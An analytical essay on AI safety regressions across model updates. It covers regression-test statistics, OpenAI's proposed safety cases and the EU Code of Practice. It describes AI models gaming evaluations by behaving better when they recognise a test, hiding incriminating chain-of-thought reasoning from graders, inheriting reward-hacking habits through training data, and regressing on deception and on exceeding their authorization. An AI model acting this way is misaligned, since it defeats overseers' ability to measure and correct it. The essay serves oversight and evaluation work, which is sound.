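Size is the most obvious difference but may not be the most important. Kim and Kim repeated their comparison of response types on models from 2 billion to 72 billion weights and found that explanations alone produced the fewest false refusals at every size. Qi and colleagues saw the loss of safety in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model. The evidence on variation between pretraining runs is thinner. Chang and colleagues found the effect at 150 million, 300 million and one billion weights, and it did not steadily decline as the models grew. They note that a single pretraining run at 7 billion weights takes about 15,000 processor-hours, which explains why few people outside large companies could repeat the test on bigger models.

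Where the new weights come from matters more. The experiments on later fine-tuning apply most directly to a business that customizes a finished chatbot, or to a developer who continues training from the deployed version. ChatGPT updates, by OpenAI's account, seem to repeat post-training from a base model instead. If the base model stays the same, Chang and colleagues' results suggest that repeating the same post-training would closely reproduce the old refusals, so a large change would more likely come from something the developer altered than from chance. If the base model is new, average scores may stay similar while the specific weaknesses change, even with the same safety data. That would fit the outside audits, which found similar average scores within model families.

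Commercial developers also include safety in post-training from the start, whereas Fraser and colleagues used data with the safety-related questions removed. Their results therefore probably overstate what an ordinary commercial update would lose. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado prevented the loss with safety examples that made up only 9% of the training data. But including safety at one stage does not protect it at the next, and the models in Lu and colleagues' experiment lost refusals they had just learned. A safety signal kept throughout training can also lose influence, as OpenAI found when it added user ratings to GPT-4o's training.

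The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues ended their post-training before that stage, and Kim and Kim trained their models only on example answers. During reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, so a small early difference between two runs can change what each one learns from afterwards. If Roon is right that this stage is a major source of variation, two commercial models post-trained from the same base could differ much more than a correlation of 0.984 suggests.

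## What establishing alignment again at each update involves

Alignment, in the sense OpenAI uses here, means that a model acts as its developer intends. Establishing it again after an update requires training the wanted behavior into the new weights and gathering evidence that the training succeeded. Some of the training can take little data, since Kim and Kim used a few hundred examples to train small models to refuse plainly harmful requests. Most of the disagreement is about the evidence, particularly how much of what a developer learned from the old version still applies to the new one.

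### From regressions to fresh proof

Updates sometimes damage behavior the developer wanted to keep. The developer can't reliably predict which behavior will suffer, because the damage depends on details of the training, including chance differences between runs. Average scores can hide the damage. A test of the old weights therefore doesn't prove anything about the new ones, and the developer has to test the new weights directly.

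Each step has good support, but the conclusion is easy to overstate, because old evidence loses only part of its value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer cares about 100 behaviors, each with a 97% chance of surviving an update. The old results are then a good guide to any one behavior. But if the behaviors survive or fail independently, the chance that all 100 survive is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can be almost certain that at least one other behavior has not survived, even though they can be fairly confident that the model still refuses to explain bomb-making. This is a strong reason to run broad tests at every update, but a weaker reason to repeat the most expensive investigation of every behavior.

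The best reply to the argument is that developers keep their tests, written specifications and training data, so each round begins ahead of the last. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and it can rerun those tests on every later model. Forethought argues that developers probably know most of the areas where models trained on their current specifications behave badly, because they have already used those specifications across billions of interactions. On this view, losing the old weights matters little as long as the developer can reproduce the good behavior and check for it.

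This is a convincing reason to doubt that every update returns safety to zero, but a less convincing reason to skip the check. Accumulated tests and data mostly record past failures, so they help much less with failures that a new capability makes possible. For example, nobody had much reason to test whether an early chatbot would complete a supply-chain attack without permission. Forethought's point about experience also applies only while the specification stays roughly the same, because a substantial revision brings back the unknown problems.

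The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported in 2025 that OpenAI planned automated tests, supplemented by deeper reviews, because developers increasingly update models without fully retraining them. Automation makes it easy to rerun the tests a company already has.

### Traits that nobody chose to keep

Some behavior passes from one model to the next without any decision by the developer. Forethought calls this direct inertia, and it happens mainly through training data that older models wrote. In one experiment that Forethought describes, researchers told a model to be a "reward hacker", one that looks for loopholes that earn a high score without doing the task properly. They kept only the written reasoning from attempts in which the model had not used a loophole, removed the instruction, and trained another model on what was left. The second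 model still acquired the tendency, so filtering out the attempts that used loopholes had not removed the habit of considering them.

Models may also learn from what people write online about "Claude" or "ChatGPT". Forethought considers this plausible because experiments have found that models pick up bad behavior from articles predicting that AI systems will behave badly, though later post-training removes most of that effect.

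Inertia only partly supports the case for accumulated progress, because it preserves unwanted traits as well as wanted ones. Forethought expects general attitudes to be much harder to change than narrow behaviors. If so, a model could lose a particular refusal in one update but keep a general tendency to flatter users, or to work around obstacles, through several.

OpenAI published guidelines in September 2026 that propose a safeguard against this kind of inheritance. According to a Chinese news report on them, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026), developers should be able to find every later use of a misaligned model's outputs, such as generating data or grading answers, and undo the effects if necessary. Through such uses, an old model's flaws can affect its successor even if the successor starts from a new base.

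### A simple model of repeated patching

A small calculation helps to show what accumulated experience would have to achieve. It is purely illustrative. Suppose that each update fixes a share *f* of the known failures and adds *r* new ones, and that the developer has discovered all of the outstanding failures by the time of the next update. If *N* failures are outstanding before an update, the number afterwards is

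N(new) = (1 − f)N + r

The number of failures stops changing when an update adds as many as it fixes, which happens when fN = r, or N = r/f. With f = 0.5 and r = 4, it settles at 8. A developer who starts with 20 failures would have 14 after one update, then 11, then 9.5 on average, approaching 8. One who starts with none would have 4, then 6, then 7, also approaching 8.

| Share of known failures fixed, *f* | New failures per update, *r* | Number outstanding in the long run |
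|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

A developer who fixes every known failure still has the four that the latest update introduced. If *f* is constant, the number of failures converges to zero only if *r* does. The accumulation argument therefore succeeds completely only if better tests and data prevent new failures from reaching users, rather than just speeding up the repair of old ones.

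The assumption that developers discover every failure in time is optimistic. If they know about only half of the outstanding failures at each update and fix half of those, they fix a quarter of the total, and the number outstanding settles at 16. Longer gaps between updates would leave more time to discover failures, so it could help that OpenAI's new safety requirements slow down its releases, as the company acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This calculation also counts all failures equally, although one failure involving a weapon could matter more than a hundred involving flattery.

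Published evidence gives only indirect information about both quantities. OpenAI's sycophancy score fell by about two thirds between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which suggests that *f* can be high when a company prioritizes a problem. But the score measures how often models failed, which can fall even if no single type of failure has been fully fixed. The result is also likely to be better than typical, since OpenAI had worked hard on this problem.

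The evidence that *r* is above zero includes GPT-5.3 Instant's lower scores on sexual content and self-harm. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld, may be a clearer case. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's Saachi Jain said the model had regressed from its predecessor on deception and on staying within its authorization. She was more explicit there than in her statement to other outlets, but still gave no scores. OpenAI caught both problems before release, as the accumulation argument would predict. It hopes to train more models from the same base, and their results in these two areas would give a rough idea of how easily it can fix such problems.

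A change in a score isn't enough to calculate *f* and *r* separately, because it shows only the number of new failures minus the number fixed. For example, GPT-4 answered 21 of 100 sensitive questions in March 2023 and 5 in June. If it had also answered those 5 in March, the update fixed 16 of the 21 failures and added none, so *f* was 76% and *r* was 0. If all 5 were new, the update fixed all 21, so *f* was 100% and *r* was 5. Over many updates, the first pattern would lead to no failures, while the second would leave 5 indefinitely.

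Readers could determine which pattern is closer to the truth for that test by using the responses that Chen and colleagues released to count the failures an update fixed and the failures it added. The tables in OpenAI's and Google's cards don't allow such a count. A useful disclosure would give both numbers for each of several successive updates, using one fixed set of prompts. It would still leave out failures that the prompts don't elicit and updates that the company never released.

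### What a regression test can detect

A regression test compares the old and new versions on the same task and asks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Whether it can find a real decline depends mostly on the number of prompts. For two separate samples of equal size, the number needed per version is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of acceptable answers. The value z₁ = 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means that the test would falsely report a difference 5% of the time if the versions were equally good. The value z₂ = 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that the test would find a real difference of the specified size four times out of five.

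GPT-5.3 Instant's self-harm score, for example, fell from 0.923 to 0.895. To detect a true fall of that size, OpenAI would need

n = 7.85 × (0.071 + 0.094) / 0.028² ≈ 1,650

prompts per version. The table applies the same formula to other changes.

| True rise in the failure rate | Prompts needed per version |
|---|---|
| 7.4% to 13.4% | about 400 |
| 7.7% to 10.5% | about 1,650 |
| 7.7% to 8.7% | about 11,800 |
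| 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,500 |

The first row corresponds to GPT-5.3 Instant's decline on sexual content, which a fairly small test could detect. The last row is more worrying because the most serious failures are often rare. An update could double the rate of such a failure, and the developer could still see nothing unusual in a test of several thousand prompts.

Developers need fewer prompts than these figures suggest if they give both versions the same prompts, which is the normal practice. Only the prompts on which the versions get different results then help show which version is better. If the responses to 6% of the prompts changed between acceptable and unacceptable, about 600 prompts in total would be enough to detect the fall from 0.923 to 0.895. But the prompts must be reasonably different from one another, because a thousand rewordings of ten requests provide much less information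 than a thousand separate requests.

Testing more categories makes false alarms more likely. If a developer tested eight independent categories, each at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 34% even if nothing had changed. Dividing the 5% among the eight categories would keep that chance below 5%, but the sample size in the first calculation would then rise from 1,650 to about 2,700 prompts per version.

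A model that has no failures in *n* independent prompts could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 prompts without a failure, that limit is 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a product that handles ten million relevant conversations.

A significant decline means that this set of weights is worse than the last one. It doesn't establish that the new training recipe is worse, since another run with a different random seed might have turned out better. The decline affects users either way, but a developer needs more than one run to decide whether to change the recipe or train again with the same one.

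### Untested properties and recognized tests

Adding more test prompts doesn't help to detect a problem that no test measures. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process in April 2025, so a larger sample would only have made it more confident in the results of tests that missed the problem. Conversations with expert testers, gradual releases and monitoring after release are better ways to find unexpected failures, because they don't require the developer to define the failure beforehand. They are slower and harder to turn into a pass-or-fail threshold, and monitoring after release finds problems only once users have encountered them.

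Testing becomes less reliable when models can recognize a test. Suppose that a model exceeds its authority in 10% of tasks when it takes them to be real, and never does so when it recognizes a test. The failure rate that the developer observes is

10% × (1 − share of tests recognized)

If the old version recognizes 20% of the tests, its measured failure rate is 8%. If the new version recognizes 80%, its measured failure rate is 2%. The developer would report that misbehavior had fallen by three quarters, although both versions act the same way in real use. A larger sample would only make this false improvement more statistically significant.

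In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI says developers should track whether models recognize that they are being tested and set "blocking thresholds", according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The term suggests that a run could not proceed if recognition exceeded a set level. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the target as "meta-gaming", in which a model realizes that it is in a test and adjusts its behavior. Recognition alone isn't necessarily harmful, since a model might notice a test and act as it always does.

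Researchers can estimate how often a model recognizes tests by looking for remarks about testing in its chain of thought. GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there, so fewer remarks could mean that it recognizes fewer tests or that it mentions them less. OpenAI's guidelines are meant to protect this evidence by keeping the chain of thought hidden from the automated graders used in training. A grader that could read it might reward reasoning that merely looks good, and the model could learn to leave out incriminating thoughts.

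OpenAI now also evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, which should help to show whether two versions' misbehavior scores are comparable.

Trials with real users avoid the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested, because the conversations are real. OpenAI already uses such trials to study emotional reliance and self-harm. They are a poor way to study an agent that might attack other companies' systems, so developers will probably depend on simulations for the most dangerous behavior.

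### OpenAI's proposed safety cases

If test scores are not enough, the developer needs an argument that connects them to real use. Other safety-critical industries call this a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Because the argument is about a particular system and context, the developer has to at least check whether it still holds after a substantial change to either one.

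In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026), OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The requirement would cover runs already under way, so the documentation would be due well before the model is finished. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behavior emerges at each level of capability.

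Under the guidelines, the documentation would cover alignment training, containment (keeping the model inside its test environment) and monitoring. According to Wallstreetcn's account of the review, a second employee writes a dissent, looking for gaps in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each has a veto. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole, the company should be ready to pause every affected run.

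The written dissent is probably the part most useful for finding regressions. A training team naturally collects evidence that its model is ready, and in April 2025 favorable numbers outweighed a vague warning from testers. A dissent gives such a warning a formal place in the decision. But the reviewers with vetoes all work for the company that wants to train the model. OpenAI would let internal oversight bodies and auditors check the case, which might help if they have enough independence and time.

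The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover training but not deployment. They might also not apply to a routine update of an ordinary chat model, which may not count as a frontier run. By November 18, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and from there to outside users. This would fill much of the gap if the reviews also cover updates that OpenAI considers minor.

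InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December 1, describes a later proposal based on capability instead. Under this plan, from Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, companies would demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a defined capability threshold. OpenAI favors basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations, but leaves open who would enforce them.

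Capability thresholds are a sensible way to decide when to test for dangers that grow with capability, but a poor way to decide when to test for regressions. The faulty GPT-4o update made the model more sycophantic without any obvious leap in ability, so it might not have crossed a threshold. Thresholds based on perplexity are especially unsuitable, because post-training can change how a model treats users without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity also misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories.

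### What the European code lets developers reuse

The safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has more precise rules on earlier evidence. It covers "systemic risks", which are large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. Companies that sign must always consider four of these: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Sycophancy isn't on that list, but when companies look for other systemic risks, they must draw on examples such as risks to public mental health. The drafters assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these obligations, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

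A company must complete a full risk assessment before it releases a model. It must reassess the model later if it has reasonable grounds to believe that changes have materially undermined its original justification. If the company made those changes deliberately, it must finish the reassessment before releasing the changed version. Different weights alone therefore don't require a new assessment. The company first decides whether the change is material, and it needs some evidence about the new version to do so.

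A company can also rely on the assessment of a different model if the new one is "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a given risk. The older model can serve as a reference only if the company understands it well and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. It must also have passed the full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

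- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other grounds to believe the risk is higher.

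The company must allow a safety margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison in its report to the EU's AI Office. If the reference model later no longer qualifies, the company has six months to find another or carry out the parts of the assessment it skipped.

The benchmark condition only makes sense for tests of dangerous capability, where a lower score is safer. A more capable successor will often fail to meet the condition, so the exemption better suits smaller models released alongside a large one. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic showing that its Opus model is safe and applying similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet.

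Behavioral regressions fall under the condition about tendencies and safeguards, which is the weakest part of the rule. A company that hasn't tested a behavior can truthfully say it knows of no difference in it. A model that qualifies for the exemption also needs no independent outside evaluation for that risk, although outsiders may be the most likely to notice what the company missed. The rule would be safer if companies had to test for behavioral differences before claiming to know of none.

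Even so, the code's general approach is reasonable. It lets a company use old evidence but requires the company to explain why that evidence still applies. Google did something similar when it reused Gemini 3.7 Flash's dangerous-capability results for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Reusing results is much easier to justify for capabilities than for refusals, which can change even when a model's abilities stay the same.

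### Old weights that stay in use

Training a safer model does not change an older model's weights, so customers get the improvements only when the new model replaces the old one. An ordinary software patch, by contrast, changes the program a customer already has. Customers who stay with a dated snapshot keep its reliability but also its known faults.

An old model can stay in use for months after its replacement is released. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six months after it released GPT-5, which had a much lower sycophancy score. Even if the old model handles only a small share of conversations, it can cause many of the remaining failures. Suppose the new model handles 90% of difficult conversations and fails in 2% of them, while the old one handles the other 10% and fails in 10% of them. The overall failure rate is then 2.8%, and the old model causes more than a third of the failures.

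An older model can also become riskier even if its weights don't change, because people keep finding new jailbreaks and connecting models to new tools. The European code partly accounts for this by treating new uses, better test methods, and serious incidents involving the model or a similar one as possible grounds for a reassessment. But the scheduled six-month updates apply only to a company's most capable models, and even those are exempt if their capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. An older model may therefore go without a new assessment until someone notices a problem.

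A developer that runs the old model on its own servers can still add a classifier, edit the system prompt or shut the model down. It loses these options once other people have downloaded the weights. Meta, for example, can release a safer Llama model but can't replace the copies of Llama 2 that people already run on their own computers.
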